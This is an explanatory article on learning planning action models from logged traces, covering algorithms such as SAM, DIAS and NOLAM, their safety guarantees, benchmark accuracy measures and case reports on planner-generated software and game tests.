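# Finding failures in AI agents with planner-generated test scenarios from models learned from logs

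## How action models are learned from logs, and what can be proved about them

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a start state to a goal. To build a test, it needs an action model, which describes each action of the system by its preconditions (the facts that must hold before the action can run) and its effects (the facts that the action changes). Engineers have traditionally written these models by hand in PDDL, the common input language of planners, which is slow and error-prone. In model learning, a program instead infers the model from traces, which are logged sequences of alternating states and actions. If the log contains complete states, the inference takes a few lines of code. It is harder to determine how far the learned model can be trusted, which depends on what the log records and what happens never to appear in it.

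### Safe Action Model Learning

*Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) presented an algorithm called Safe Action Model Learning (SAM). Under stated assumptions about the log, the model it returns is safe, meaning that every plan made with the model works in the real system. SAM splits each trace into transitions, each consisting of a pre-state, an action and a post-state. A state records every fact as either true or false, so if an order is not a gift, the state includes "the order is not a gift".

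SAM also replaces concrete objects with placeholders. If the log contains refund(Ana, order 17), the algorithm treats it as an instance of refund(c, o), where c is any customer and o is any order. It pools all logged refunds into one description, which planning researchers call lifted. A 2017 predecessor by Stern and Juba learned every concrete action separately, so its model of a world with eight blocks could not be used in a world with nine.

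For each action in the log, SAM does the following.

1. It starts with every possible fact about the action's parameters, and the negation of every such fact, as a precondition. The list of effects starts empty.
2. For each logged transition, it strikes out every precondition that was false in the pre-state. The action ran, so nothing false at that moment can have been necessary.
3. For the same transition, it adds to the effects everything that is true in the post-state and was false in the pre-state. Only effects change facts, so the action must have caused the change.

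Whatever survives the striking-out stays in the model as a precondition.

Suppose a refund desk's log records three facts: whether the customer is verified, whether the order is a gift, and whether the order has already been refunded. The log contains two refunds, both to verified customers for orders that had not yet been refunded. The only difference is that the first order was a gift.

| Point in the run | Remaining preconditions of refund(c, o) | Effects |
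|---|---|---|
| Start | verified, not verified, gift, not gift, refunded, not refunded | none |
| After the gift order | verified, gift, not refunded | refunded |
| After the ordinary order | verified, not refunded | refunded |

The two orders differ on "gift", so SAM removes it from the preconditions. Both orders came from verified customers, so SAM keeps "verified" as a precondition, whether or not the desk's software checks verification. One logged refund to an unverified customer would remove it, because "verified" would then be false in the pre-state of an action that ran. ("Not verified" would not come back, since the gift order has already eliminated it.) Until the log contains such a refund, a planner using the model cannot build a scenario in which an unverified customer gets a refund.

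### Why the plans work

Write L for the learned model and R for the real one. Juba and colleagues define L as safe if, for every state s and action a,

pre_L(a) ⊆ s ⟹ pre_R(a) ⊆ s and a_L(s) = a_R(s).

If the real system allows an action wherever the learned model does, and both reach the same next state, then a plan made with the model will work in the real system. The proof is by induction on the plan's steps. The first action runs and leads to the predicted state, so the second action runs, and so on to the goal.

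The proof that SAM's model is safe shows that, throughout the run, the learned preconditions include all the real ones and the learned effects are a subset of the real ones. Both are true at the start, because SAM begins with every possible precondition and no effects. SAM never removes a real precondition, because it removes only those that were false in some state where the action ran. It adds an effect only when a fact changed during the action, so every effect it adds is real. Therefore, if all the learned preconditions hold in a state, all the real ones hold too, and the action will run.

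Effects that SAM misses do not change the next state in any case where the learned model allows the action. Suppose that a refund also marks the customer as contacted, and that in both logged cases somebody had already contacted the customer. SAM does not list "contacted" as an effect, because it was already true before each refund. For the same reason, SAM keeps "contacted" as a precondition. The learned model therefore allows a refund only when the customer is already marked as contacted, and the missing effect changes nothing in those states. The same argument covers every missed effect. Since no learned effect can contradict a real one, the learned model and the real model predict the same next state.

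The guarantee therefore depends on keeping the superfluous precondition. Juba and colleagues also prove that no other safe model consistent with the same traces allows more plans than SAM's does. At the refund desk, a learner that dropped "verified" after two transitions would be guessing, because those transitions fit a desk that requires verification as well as one that does not. If the desk does require it, the guess would lead to plans that fail.

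### What the proof assumes, and how many traces it takes

The guarantee holds only if actions are deterministic and the log correctly records every relevant fact in every state, along with each action's name and the objects filling its parameters. Preconditions and effects must also be lists of facts or negated facts, with no "or" and no effects that occur only under certain conditions.

The facts in the log must also be sufficient to express the real rules. Suppose the desk refuses refunds after thirty days, but the log doesn't record the age of an order. SAM's list of candidates then never contained the real precondition, so the first inclusion does not hold even before the run begins, and a plan that refunds an old order will fail.

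A single recording error can permanently remove a real precondition from the model, because SAM deletes preconditions and never restores them. If a log once records "not verified" for a verified customer when an action is taken, SAM drops "verified" from that action's preconditions, even if the action requires it. Juba and colleagues think SAM could be adapted to random noise if all facts have the same error rate or if the rates are known, although the model would then be safe only with high probability. If the environment is also random and each fact has its own unknown error rate, they judge that learning a safe model is impossible in principle, because a real precondition that is sometimes misrecorded looks the same in the logs as a fact that is often true when the action is taken but isn't required.

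The basic version of SAM also requires each parameter of an action to stand for a different object. For example, if merge(x, y) merges two customer accounts, and a log shows that account 5 was locked after somebody merged it with itself, we can't tell from that record whether a merge locks the first account, the second, or both. An extended version of the algorithm represents these possibilities with a logical "or". It then splits the action into variants, each usable only where the outcome is certain. The number of variants can grow exponentially with the number of ambiguities.

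Safety costs completeness, since some solvable problems have no plan in the learned model. Juba and colleagues bound how often this happens. Let S be the number of ways to attach the logged facts to the parameters of the actions. With

m ≥ (1/ε) · (2 ln 3 · S + ln(1/δ))

traces, SAM returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a safe model that fails to solve a new problem with probability at most ε. The derivation is short. Each attached fact can appear in the preconditions positively, negatively or not at all, and likewise in the effects, so there are 3^(2S) possible models. Any one model that would break on more than a share ε of traces survives m independent traces with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). Multiplying by the number of models, requiring the product to stay below δ and solving for m gives the bound.

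Planning researchers use the word domain for the actions and kinds of fact that a family of problems shares. In the paper's small delivery domain, with one truck action and two loading actions, S is 6, and 324 traces suffice for ε = δ = 5 per cent. For the refund desk, S is 3, there are 729 possible models, and the same calculation gives 192 traces. The number of customers and orders does not affect the calculation. On standard benchmarks, far fewer traces were needed in practice, one or two per domain.

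This theorem assumes that the new problem comes from the same distribution as the logged ones, and that a planner produced the traces by solving the logged problems. If the desk almost never refunds unverified customers, a model that cannot handle such refunds still easily meets the bound. The theorem does not cover situations missing from the log, which are mostly what people who build tests are looking for.

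### Logs without states

Many systems log commands but not the states between them. *ARMS* (Wu, Yang and Jiang, 2007) can learn from such logs if it is given the types of object, the predicates (the kinds of fact that a state can record, such as whether an order is a gift), the initial state, the sequence of actions with their parameters, and the facts that hold at the goal. It first replaces concrete objects with their types. It then counts how often pairs of actions occur together with shared objects, and assumes that some fact connects the actions in each frequent pair. For example, if lifting a crate often precedes loading it, the lift may create a fact that the load needs, both may need the same fact and the lift leaves it intact, or the load may restore a fact that the lift removed.

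Each such requirement becomes a logical clause, weighted by how often the pair occurs. Other clauses come from facts that often hold before the first action or after the last, and from general rules about well-formed actions. A weighted MAX-SAT solver then searches for truth values that satisfy clauses with as much total weight as possible, and those values determine the model.

Wu and colleagues say that the model may be wrong, and they intended it as a draft for human editors. The general rules can also cause errors. Under one of them, every action should delete at least one fact, but the refund action above deletes none unless someone records a fact such as "refund pending" for it to delete. Because the clauses are weighted, the solver can break this rule, but the correct model then loses the weight of that clause.

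Another way to learn an action model is to use a planner. *Learning Strips Action Models with Classical Planning* (Aineto, Jiménez and Onaindia, 2018) translates the learning problem into a planning problem, and FAMA, which the same group published in 2019, belongs to this line of work. The translated problem has three kinds of action. Some edit the model, for example by deleting a precondition of "refund" or adding an effect. Others apply the edited actions to the logged start states, and the rest check that the logged end states result. The first steps of a plan for the translated problem therefore write an action model, and the later steps run that model on every example.

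The input can be just pairs of initial and final states, in which case the planner also has to fill in the actions between them. Aineto and colleagues prove that any solution fits the examples and that the translation excludes no possible model. Neither result covers plans later made with the learned model. The method is also slow, because planning in general can take exponential time, whereas SAM makes one pass through the data.

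LOCM, a family of systems from the early 2010s, learns from action names and their arguments, without being given states or predicates. It represents each type of object as a small state machine that changes state as actions involve the object. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2025), in *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone*, used a small example to show why LOCM remains heuristic. In the example, one action needs two flags, each set by a different action, and clears both. A single flag is enough to explain why this action never occurs twice in a row, so LOCM finds one flag and misses the other.

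Their own method, SIFT, tests every possible hidden fact in turn. Each hypothesis names the actions that affect a fact. SIFT assumes that effects always change something, so these actions must alternate between making the fact true and making it false. For example, a log might show a robot picking up an object, moving, dropping the object and picking it up again. The hypothesis "some fact about the object changes at each pick-up and each drop" passes, because pick-up can make the fact true and drop can make it false. "Some fact changes at pick-ups only" fails, because both pick-ups would have to make the fact true, with nothing making it false in between. These checks reduce to a form of logical satisfiability that a computer can solve in linear time, and SIFT has processed graphs with hundreds of thousands of states. The hypotheses that pass become the model's predicates.

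Gösgens and colleagues prove that, given a sufficiently complete set of traces, the learned model accepts every logged trace and rejects any logged action at a point in a trace where the real system would have rejected it. They also prove that every domain has a finite set of traces that, together with information about which states coincide, determines it exactly. There is no known general way to certify that a given log is such a set, and they suspect the question may be undecidable. Random traces fail in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, for example, because most get stuck in dead ends.

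The predicates that SIFT discovers also have no names, so when testing, someone has to work out which of them means "refunded" before writing a goal or a forbidden condition. The related *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (2026) also allows partial observations of the hidden states, which may suit real logs better.

### Logs without action parameters

Game logs often have the opposite gap. The engine has the full state at each moment, but the log records only that the player did "pickup", without the item or the place. *Planning Domain Model Acquisition from State Traces without Action Parameters* (Balyo, Suda and colleagues, 2024) shows that a proposed answer can be checked quickly, but that finding one is at least as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same up to a renaming of their nodes.

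Their proof takes two networks and builds a transition for each, both with the same action name. In each transition, an "edge" fact becomes true for every edge of the corresponding network. An action with one parameter per node can explain both transitions exactly when renaming the nodes of one network can turn it into the other.

The construction needs actions with very many parameters, but ordinary actions have few. L1, an algorithm by Balyo and colleagues, counts the distinct objects involved in each transition's changes and uses the largest count as the number of parameters. It then uses a satisfiability solver to look for an assignment of objects that explains every transition. If no such assignment exists, it adds a parameter. The resulting model fits the logged transitions, but Balyo and colleagues do not claim that it is safe.

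The count can be misleading, as in the refund desk example. A refund changes only "refunded", which concerns the order. L1 would therefore give the refund action one parameter and leave out the customer, along with any rule about verification. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (Reiter, Gebler and Geffner, 2026) reports this weakness on benchmarks. When L1's developers ran the algorithm on that paper's traces, it could not express preconditions about objects that don't appear in any effect in four of the domains.

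DIAS, which Reiter and colleagues propose, takes the same input but replaces the solver with gradient descent. A neural network reads the state and its changes and assigns objects to a fixed number of slots, which stand in for the missing parameters. For each fact over these slots, DIAS stores the probabilities that the fact is a precondition, that the action makes it true, and that the action makes it false. Training adjusts these probabilities until the predicted next states match the logged ones. Among models that predict equally well, training favors those with few effects and many preconditions, as SAM does. After training, DIAS includes in the model every precondition and effect whose probability is above one half.

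DIAS tolerates some noise in the states, and in most benchmark domains it recovered an equivalent model in every run. It needs known predicates with one or two arguments and a different object for each parameter. It has no stated guarantee that the learned model matches the real one.

### Numbers and noise

Real systems have balances, quantities and deadlines, which lists of true and false facts cannot capture. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) extends SAM to such variables with an algorithm named N-SAM. The log must contain the exact value of every variable in every state, without errors. The learned model can still be safe because, if the real conditions are linear inequalities such as "the amount is at most 100", any state between logged states satisfies them too. Logged refunds of 20 and 80 euros therefore show that a refund of 50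 is allowed, but they don't establish whether one of 90 is.

N-SAM adds an action to its model only after observing it in n + 1 affinely independent states, where n is the number of numeric variables. With two variables, this means three states that do not lie on one line. Until then, it treats the action as impossible in every state. The improved version, N-SAM\*, includes every action that occurs in the log at least once. Mordoch and colleagues prove that it remains safe and that no safe learner can work with fewer examples, provided the computation introduces no rounding errors. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic does not meet this condition exactly.

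*Action Model Learning from Noisy Traces* (Lamanna and Serafini, 2024) handles noisy logs by treating preconditions, effects and observations as random variables in one probabilistic model. Its method, NOLAM, takes traces whose states come from unreliable sensors and computes the probability that each fact is a precondition or an effect of each action. The user can take the most probable model or sample several. A single false "not verified" only lowers a probability, whereas SAM would permanently delete a line from its model. Mordoch and colleagues count NOLAM among the methods that offer no guarantee about the resulting plans. However, sampling several models shows where they disagree, information that SAM's single model doesn't provide.

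### Language models as learners

*Language Models Can Infer Action Semantics for Symbolic Planners from Environment Feedback* (Zhu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes PSALM, a method that collects its own log. PSALM starts with the predicates, the action names, one problem to solve and a simulator that it can reset at will. A language model generates a sequence of actions, and the simulator executes them until one fails. The language model then proposes preconditions and effects based on the changes of state and the error message, which in the paper's simulators names an unsatisfied precondition.

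Each guess enters a memory with full confidence, which is multiplied by 0.8 for each later round that does not repeat the guess. A simple parser also adds entries from the same messages and state changes, and these never decay. A planner uses the current model to try to solve the problem, and the loop stops when a plan reaches the goal.

That stopping rule tests the learned model on only one route through one problem. Zhu and colleagues note that reaching the goal does not imply that the model is correct, although PSALM recovered the full model in all seven of their domains. PSALM relies heavily on error messages. If a production log recorded only "request failed", the parser could extract nothing from it and the language model would have far less information.

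*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) introduces a language-model agent that writes PDDL files without needing a log. The agent works from a prose description of the domain and the problem, and from the names and parameters of the target actions. It can call a syntax checker, a planner, and a second language model that reads the prose and the proposed plan, but not the PDDL, and looks for steps that make no sense. The agent chooses which tool to use next, for up to fifty iterations.

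The planner's plans are correct relative to the drafted model, but that model has no proven relation to the real system. Laule and colleagues stress that a solvable model may still misdescribe the task, so they evaluate by executing the plans in separate simulators. Where traces exist, they can be used to check the draft with little effort, since the draft is wrong if it forbids a logged transition or mispredicts its outcome.

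### Why fitting the log does not make a model correct

A model is consistent with a log if it allows every logged action and predicts every logged result. After the two refunds, eight of the 729 possible models are consistent. The real precondition may be "verified", "not refunded", both or neither. A refund also may or may not make the customer verified, because the customer was already verified in both transitions. All eight models allow a refund to a verified customer whose order is not yet refunded, and they predict the same outcome there. SAM's model allows refunds in exactly those states, so it does not matter which of the eight is real. It does matter if a planner plans a refund in any other state, because the eight models differ on whether the refund is allowed there.

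A learner that accepts any consistent model chooses among the eight consistent models using criteria that don't come from the log. ARMS favors small models, and FAMA returns whichever model its planner finds first. Juba and colleagues give the extreme example of a model with correct effects and no preconditions. It is consistent with every trace the real system could produce, but its plans can fail at the first step. They also warn that "sound" in the FAMA literature means that the learned model fits the examples, which does not guarantee that its plans will work.

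Adding more successful actions to the log does not help, because they are only positive examples of when an action can run. No number of successful refunds can refute the model without preconditions, but a rejected refund would. Suppose the log also showed that the desk rejected an attempt to refund an unverified customer whose order was not yet refunded. Of the two remaining candidate preconditions, only "verified" was false at that moment, so it must be a real precondition.

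Aineto and Scala's *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) systematically uses such failures. Its algorithm represents the set of models consistent with the log by two boundaries: a safe model like SAM's, and a permissive model that allows every action the log has not shown to be impossible. Successes expand what the safe model allows, and failures narrow what the permissive model allows. The log does not determine whether actions allowed only by the permissive model are possible. Many application logs record rejected requests, which are worth keeping in the traces if the rejection came from the system's rules and not from, say, a network timeout.

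Variety matters more than volume in successful traces too. In one run on Logistics, a benchmark about moving packages between cities, DIAS wrongly learned that a package can be unloaded only in a city that has a second location besides the airport. This happened because Reiter and colleagues had drawn all the training data from a single small map where every city had one.

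## How accurate learned models are when measured

Researchers have measured the accuracy of learned models mainly on planning benchmarks, where they generate the traces from a known PDDL file and can compare the learned model with that file. For years each group used its own method. Stern, Lamanna and colleagues, in *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms* (2025), reviewed the publications on nine learning algorithms and found only three that checked whether a planner could solve problems with the learned model. They proposed a common set of measures and a benchmark called AMLGym.

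### Comparing the text of two models

Six of the nine publications compared the learned model line by line with a reference model. For an action a, let pre_L(a) be its preconditions in the learned model and pre_R(a) those in the reference model. Then

syntactic precision = |pre_L(a) ∩ pre_R(a)| / |pre_L(a)|

syntactic recall = |pre_L(a) ∩ pre_R(a)| / |pre_R(a)|

Precision falls when the learned model contains extra preconditions, and recall falls when it is missing real ones. The same formulas apply to effects, and the score for a whole model is the average of the scores for its actions.

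Stern and colleagues give the example of unload(ℓ, t, p), in which truck t at location ℓ unloads package p. The reference model requires the truck to be at ℓ and the package to be in the truck, while the learned model requires both the truck and the package to be at ℓ. One of the two learned preconditions is correct, so precision is 1/2. One of the two real preconditions was learned, so recall is also 1/2. The effects match exactly, so their precision and recall are both 1.

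This learned action is useless despite its precision of 1/2. A package in a truck is not also at a location, so the model forbids every real unloading and allows only the "unloading" of packages that are already there. A planner could therefore never use it to deliver anything. If the refund desk from the previous section didn't actually check verification, SAM's model, which requires "verified" and "not refunded", would also have a precision of 1/2, but every plan made with it would still work.

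Superfluous preconditions are often harmless because they follow from the real ones. In the Transport benchmark, the L1 algorithm of Balyo and colleagues learned that a truck can drive along a road only if a road also leads back, which the domain's rules guarantee anyway. Others hold only by chance in the logs. In the Woodworking logs, every part that received spray varnish was small and of natural colour, so L1 made both properties preconditions of spray varnishing. A syntactic score counts both kinds of precondition as errors, although only the second kind rules out actions that the real system allows.

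### Comparing predictions

Predictive measures need no reference text, but somebody must be able to try actions in the real environment. Take a set of test states, and let app_L(a) be those in which the learned model allows action a and app_R(a) those in which the environment does. Then

applicability precision = |app_L(a) ∩ app_R(a)| / |app_L(a)|

applicability recall = |app_L(a) ∩ app_R(a)| / |app_R(a)|

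If the model doesn't allow the action in any of the test states, precision is 1 by convention and recall is 0. In test generation, low precision produces scenarios with steps that the system will reject. When recall is low, whole kinds of scenario never appear, such as refunds to unverified customers.

Recall also depends on which states go into the test set. If 90 of 100 states in which the desk would grant a refund involve verified customers, SAM's refund action scores 0.9. If the test states reflect the same habits as the log, the same incomplete model may score 1.0.

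Let Δ_L be the changes the learned model predicts for an action in a given state, and Δ_R the changes that actually occur. Effect precision is |Δ_L ∩ Δ_R| / |Δ_L|, and effect recall is |Δ_L ∩ Δ_R| / |Δ_R|. Suppose a refund marks the order as refunded and closes a support ticket, but the model predicts only the first change. Precision is 1 and recall is 1/2. A test that compares the final state with the model's prediction would then report a correct refund as a fault.

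These effect scores cover only states in which both the model and the environment allow the action. If a model never allows an action, its errors about that action's effects don't lower the score.

### Comparing plans

The remaining measures require a planner and a set of test problems. The solving ratio is the share of problems for which the planner, within fixed time and memory limits, finds a plan that reaches the goal in the real environment. The false plan ratio is the share for which it finds a plan that fails there, either because a step cannot be executed or because the goal is not met at the end. The planner finds no plan for the remaining problems.

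*From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) extracts action models from a trained neural network. It attributes plans with impossible steps to actions that the model wrongly allows, and many of the unsolved problems to actions that it wrongly forbids.

Stern and colleagues calculate the false plan ratio as a share of all test problems, whereas the *Problem solving* page of AMLGym's documentation describes it as a share of the plans produced. In the Barman domain, the learner ROSAME yielded working plans for 4 per cent of the problems and false plans for 38 per cent, so about 90 per cent of the plans it produced were false. The share of plans produced is the relevant figure for a tester who turns each plan into a scenario.

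### The AMLGym results

AMLGym uses 20 domains from the learning tracks of the International Planning Competition, with 1 to 12 actions and 3 to 25 predicates each. For each domain, Stern and colleagues generated ten training traces of 5 to 45 states. A planner with the correct model steered the agent towards a goal, but the agent had a 20 per cent chance of taking a random action instead, after which the planner made a new plan. The planner looked for the shortest plan in 30 per cent of the problems and accepted any plan it could find quickly in the rest. The mixture matters because an optimal agent in the Barman domain always refills a used glass, so its traces would never show a glass being cleaned and then filled.

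The predictive measures use the states of 100 more traces, generated in the same way. The plan measures use up to ten problems per domain, each with a 60-second limit.

Stern and colleagues tested four learners. Two of them, SAM and the noise-tolerant NOLAM, appeared in the previous section. OffLAM is designed for traces with missing facts, and ROSAME is a neural method designed for noisy ones. Averaging the published results over the 20 domains gives these figures:

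| Mean over 20 domains | SAM | OffLAM | NOLAM | ROSAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic precision (preconditions) | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Syntactic recall (preconditions) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Applicability precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Applicability recall | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Effect precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Effect recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
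| Solving ratio | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| False plan ratio | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

SAM produced no false plans in any domain, as expected from its proof. But with SAM's models, the planner solved no problems in Nomystery or TPP, one in ten in Elevators and one in five in Rovers. Stern and colleagues attribute this mainly to unnecessary negative preconditions. SAM and NOLAM can learn such preconditions, but none of the 20 domains needs them. In TPP, SAM's applicability recall was 0.27, while its effect scores were perfect. A test generator using that model would have produced no scenarios for any of the TPP problems.

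Recall alone does not predict how many problems the planner can solve. SAM's recall was lower in Satellite (0.77) than in Elevators (0.87), yet the planner solved every problem in Satellite and almost none in Elevators. The result depends on whether the goals require the forbidden actions.

Negative preconditions may also explain why SAM's results in AMLGym differ from older ones. In 2021, Juba and colleagues reported that SAM had recovered the real model in every test domain, and that in Floortile it needed 16 transitions while FAMA needed 52. In AMLGym, SAM's Floortile model has a syntactic precision of 0.41.

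OffLAM has the best averages, but all its plans failed in two domains, which account for all its false plans. In Childsnack, its model lacked a precondition about a constant (an object named in the model itself). Only SAM's implementation could handle such preconditions. OffLAM's syntactic precision in Childsnack was 0.97.

The failure in Goldminer is more worrying for testing with such models. One real action deletes a fact, but the training traces never showed the deletion, so OffLAM left it out of the action's effects. The planner then produced plans whose later steps failed because of the missing effect, even though OffLAM's model had scored 1.00 on all four predictive measures on the 100 test traces. SAM and NOLAM missed the same effect but kept the absence of the fact as a precondition, so the omission did no harm, as with "contacted" at the refund desk. SAM's model solved every problem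 despite a syntactic precision of 0.39.

The training and test states both came from a planner that had the correct model, so its search was not biased toward states where a learned model is wrong. The search of a planner using the learned model may be, because when an error makes a goal look easier to reach, the search will tend to find plans that rely on that error, as Stern and colleagues point out. High predictive scores on logged states are therefore weak evidence that plans made with the model will work, and a test generator needs those plans.

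ROSAME's low scores may partly reflect how it was tested. It is built to handle noisy traces, but these traces had no noise, and Stern and colleagues did not tune its settings. Its results varied little across five runs in each domain.

### Newer measurements

AMLGym now also includes learners that choose their own actions instead of reading a finished log, though its *Tutorial AAMAS 2026* still has ten traces per domain, generated from a known reference model.

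*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) adapted the same data procedure and measures to six harder domains, where actions can have effects that occur only under certain conditions or that reach objects not named in the action. Each learner had 100 actions to learn from. In the puzzle domain Nurikabe, Conditional-SAM, which extends SAM to such effects, scored 100 per cent on all four predictive measures, yet the planner completed none of the tasks with its model. The learned preconditions were often so complex that the planner ran out of time. The planner completed 96 per cent of the same tasks with the model from OHCAM, the paper's proposed learner, which picks the actions on which its competing hypotheses disagree most.

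In the elevator domain Miconic, a method called Cluster&Intersect learned a model that underestimated how many passengers board at a stop. Every plan still worked, because an elevator may visit a floor twice without penalty. A model can therefore have a solving ratio of 100 per cent and still predict some outcomes incorrectly. A test that used this model to check the passenger list after each stop would raise false alarms.

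### Results for logs without action parameters

Balyo and colleagues compared L1 with SAM and Extended SAM, which also take the parameters as input. SAM could not run on 5 of the 18 domains, because their traces bind one object to several parameters. The published counts for all 18 domains add up to 218 missing preconditions and 123 superfluous ones in L1's models, compared with 28 missing and 1,684 superfluous in Extended SAM's.

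Balyo and colleagues combine such counts into a fidelity score, where m is the number of matching preconditions and effects:

fidelity = m / (m + missing preconditions + 0.2 · superfluous preconditions + missing effects + superfluous effects)

By this score, L1 beats Extended SAM in 10 of the 18 domains. The factor 0.2, which the paper calls arbitrary, reflects the view that a human modeller can delete an unneeded precondition more easily than think of a missing one. That weighting suits a draft model that a person will edit. In automatic test generation nobody edits the model, so each of L1's 218 missing preconditions could let a planner build a scenario around a step that the real system does not allow.

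Reiter and colleagues tested their differentiable learner, DIAS, on problems larger than any in its training data. They trained it on a random walk through one small problem per domain. For 500 states from each of three larger problems, they compared which successor states the learned and real models allow. Given only action names, DIAS matched the real model exactly in all ten runs for 9 of 14 domains, and in some runs for three more. L1 recovered 6 of 13 domains from one training walk per domain.

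The averages again look better than the individual models, which matters because a tester would be working with only one model. In Sokoban, DIAS reached a mean recall of 0.98, but only two of the ten models were complete, again because of dead ends. In Hanoi, the mean precision was 0.90, but nine of the ten runs were perfect, so the tenth must have been close to zero.

Noise made the learned models much less accurate. When Reiter and colleagues flipped an average of one fact per transition, DIAS recovered the exact model in all five runs in only three domains, and in seven others it failed to do so in any run. On a real robot arm with about 5 per cent noise, Jewett and colleagues found that OHCAM's models solved all the test tasks after 250 actions. The models from Conditional-SAM and Cluster&Intersect yielded no plans for the block-stacking tasks.

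### What the benchmarks leave out

In AMLGym, the "real system" is itself a PDDL file. The learner receives that file with the preconditions and effects emptied out, so it starts with the predicates, types and action parameters that describe the world. These can't omit a fact the model needs, such as the age of an order in the refund model. *Domain Model Acquisition from Binary Traces* (2026) relaxes the requirement a little by learning which bit of a raw state vector stands for which fact, but it still takes the predicate definitions, types and action signatures as input. The log of a deployed AI agent contains messages, tool calls and replies, and somebody first has to extract facts from them. None of the figures above includes the errors made in that step.

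The benchmark logs are also unusually informative because every action occurs at least once and about one step in five is random. A production log reflects the habits of its users, so an action that nobody took will be missing from the model and from every test.

AMLGym includes only problems that have a solution in the reference model, so the false plan ratio does not measure how often a planner using a learned model finds a plan to reach a state that the real system can never enter. This limits its use for testers, who often want to know whether a forbidden state is reachable at all.

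Some of the measures can be estimated for a real system without a reference model. Held-out traces of successful actions are enough to estimate applicability recall and the effect scores. Estimating applicability precision also requires cases in which the system refused an action, so it depends on whether the log keeps rejected requests. Measuring the false plan ratio requires running the plans in the system or a copy of it.

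## Case reports from game and software testing

Testers ran planner-generated plans on real software long before anyone combined such plans with models learned from logs. In most cases they were testing the software itself, with no agent making its own decisions. A script executed the plan, and if the outcome differed from the prediction, either the program or the model was wrong. This work is relevant to testing AI agents because the testers had to work out how to derive worthwhile start states and goals from an action model.

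### Tests planned from hand-written models

In the 1990s a group at Colorado State University, led by Adele Howe and Anneliese von Mayrhauser, used a planner to generate tests for the command interface of a robotic tape library, which moves data tapes around a large silo and into the drives that read them. The planner took the place of a human operator with a goal, such as getting a particular tape out of a drive. *Benchmark Planning Problems from Storage Technology Software Test Generation Domain* contains the group's model, which has 11 actions and 25 predicates, and six typical test problems, such as moving one tape within the silo and dismounting another. The group concluded in 1997 that planning was a viable way to generate such tests. It also found that its generator and one built with software-engineering methods complemented each other.

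The main weakness was the planners available at the time. The group ran six planners on more than 200 problems, some from the tape library, and no planner solved every problem. Because most planners either succeeded or failed quickly, the group wrote a program that switched between the six. It solved more problems than any single planner but took more computing time. The group also had to rewrite its model without "or" conditions and conditional effects, because only a couple of the planners could process them.

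Memon, Pollack and Soffa (1999), in *Using a Goal-driven Approach to Generate Test Cases for GUIs*, applied planning to graphical interfaces. They reasoned that a tester usually knows what a user wants to achieve and can state that goal more easily than list the clicks. In their example, a user of a small drawing editor has several files in various folders and wants a new file containing two particular shapes. Their program first analyses the menus. Clicking "Edit" only opens a menu, so the program merges "Edit" and "Cut" into one action. This kind of merging reduces twenty buttons to six planning actions. The tester then writes the preconditions and effects for each action.

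A single plan can yield many tests. In one plan for the drawing task, the user loads a file, merges two others into it and saves the result. The two merges can happen in either order, which gives two tests. Each of the four steps also requires the user to find a folder, by clicking either "Home" or "Up" and then going down. If both routes are open at every step, the plan yields 2 · 2⁴ = 32 click sequences, and the planner has to find the high-level plan only once. When a developer changes one dialog box, the tester can keep that plan and replace only the clicks inside the box.

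After every step, the program also checks whether the interface is in the state the model predicts. Without these checks, a wrong screen early in the test could make every later click land on the wrong button. The checks serve as the test's oracle, the procedure that decides whether the observed behaviour counts as a failure. Memon, Pollack and Soffa (2001) named the system PATHS in *Hierarchical GUI Test Case Generation Using Automated Planning* and evaluated its practicality in controlled experiments that generated tests for Microsoft's WordPad.

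Bozic, Tazl and Wotawa (2019), in *Chatbot Testing Using AI Planning*, applied the idea to chatbots, where an oracle is harder to write. A tester can easily check whether a menu opened, but a chatbot can give the same correct answer in many wordings, so there is no exact text to compare it with. Bozic and Wotawa (2019), in *Testing Chatbots Using Metamorphic Relations*, tried a method in which the tester specifies a relation that should hold between several runs instead of an expected answer. For a hotel-booking system like the one they tested, such a relation might be that rephrasing a request must not change the booking. *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (2026) still lists weak oracles and overly simple test scenarios as limitations of the field's tools. If the bot acts on a database, a test can avoid part of the oracle problem by checking which room the bot booked instead of what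 it wrote.

### A role-playing game modelled from its logs

In all these projects, a person wrote the action model. *On Automating Video Game Regression Testing by Planning and Learning* (Balyo, Youngblood and colleagues, 2024) instead combines planning with models learned from logs. In regression testing, a studio repeats the same tests after every code change to see whether the change broke anything. Studios often script these tests, and somebody has to rewrite the scripts as the game develops.

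The workflow involves a game developer, who need not know PDDL, and a modeller, who knows PDDL but need not know how to program games. The developer supplies detailed logs of the game. An incremental learning program (the first section introduced the group's own learner, L1) drafts an action model from the logs and revises it as new logs arrive. The modeller corrects the draft.

For the classes of the program that govern play, the logs must record the values of all variables, arrays and other data structures, every change to them, and the player action each change belongs to. The values must then be translated into true-or-false facts. For instance, if a counter of apples in the player's bag goes from 0 to 1, the translated trace might show "has apple" as false before the action and true after it.

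Balyo and colleagues tried the workflow on a simple role-playing game that the makers of the Unity game engine publish as a tutorial. The learner produced a first version of the model, and the modeller corrected it by hand. The resulting model has four actions. FF, a well-known planner from 2001, then found a plan in 0.01 seconds, and a program carried out the plan in the game by simulating key presses.

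Running a plan through key presses also tests the game's controls and the layout of the level. A script that calls the game's internal functions can put an item directly in the player's bag, but a script that presses keys has to walk the character to the item and will fail if a rock blocks the way.

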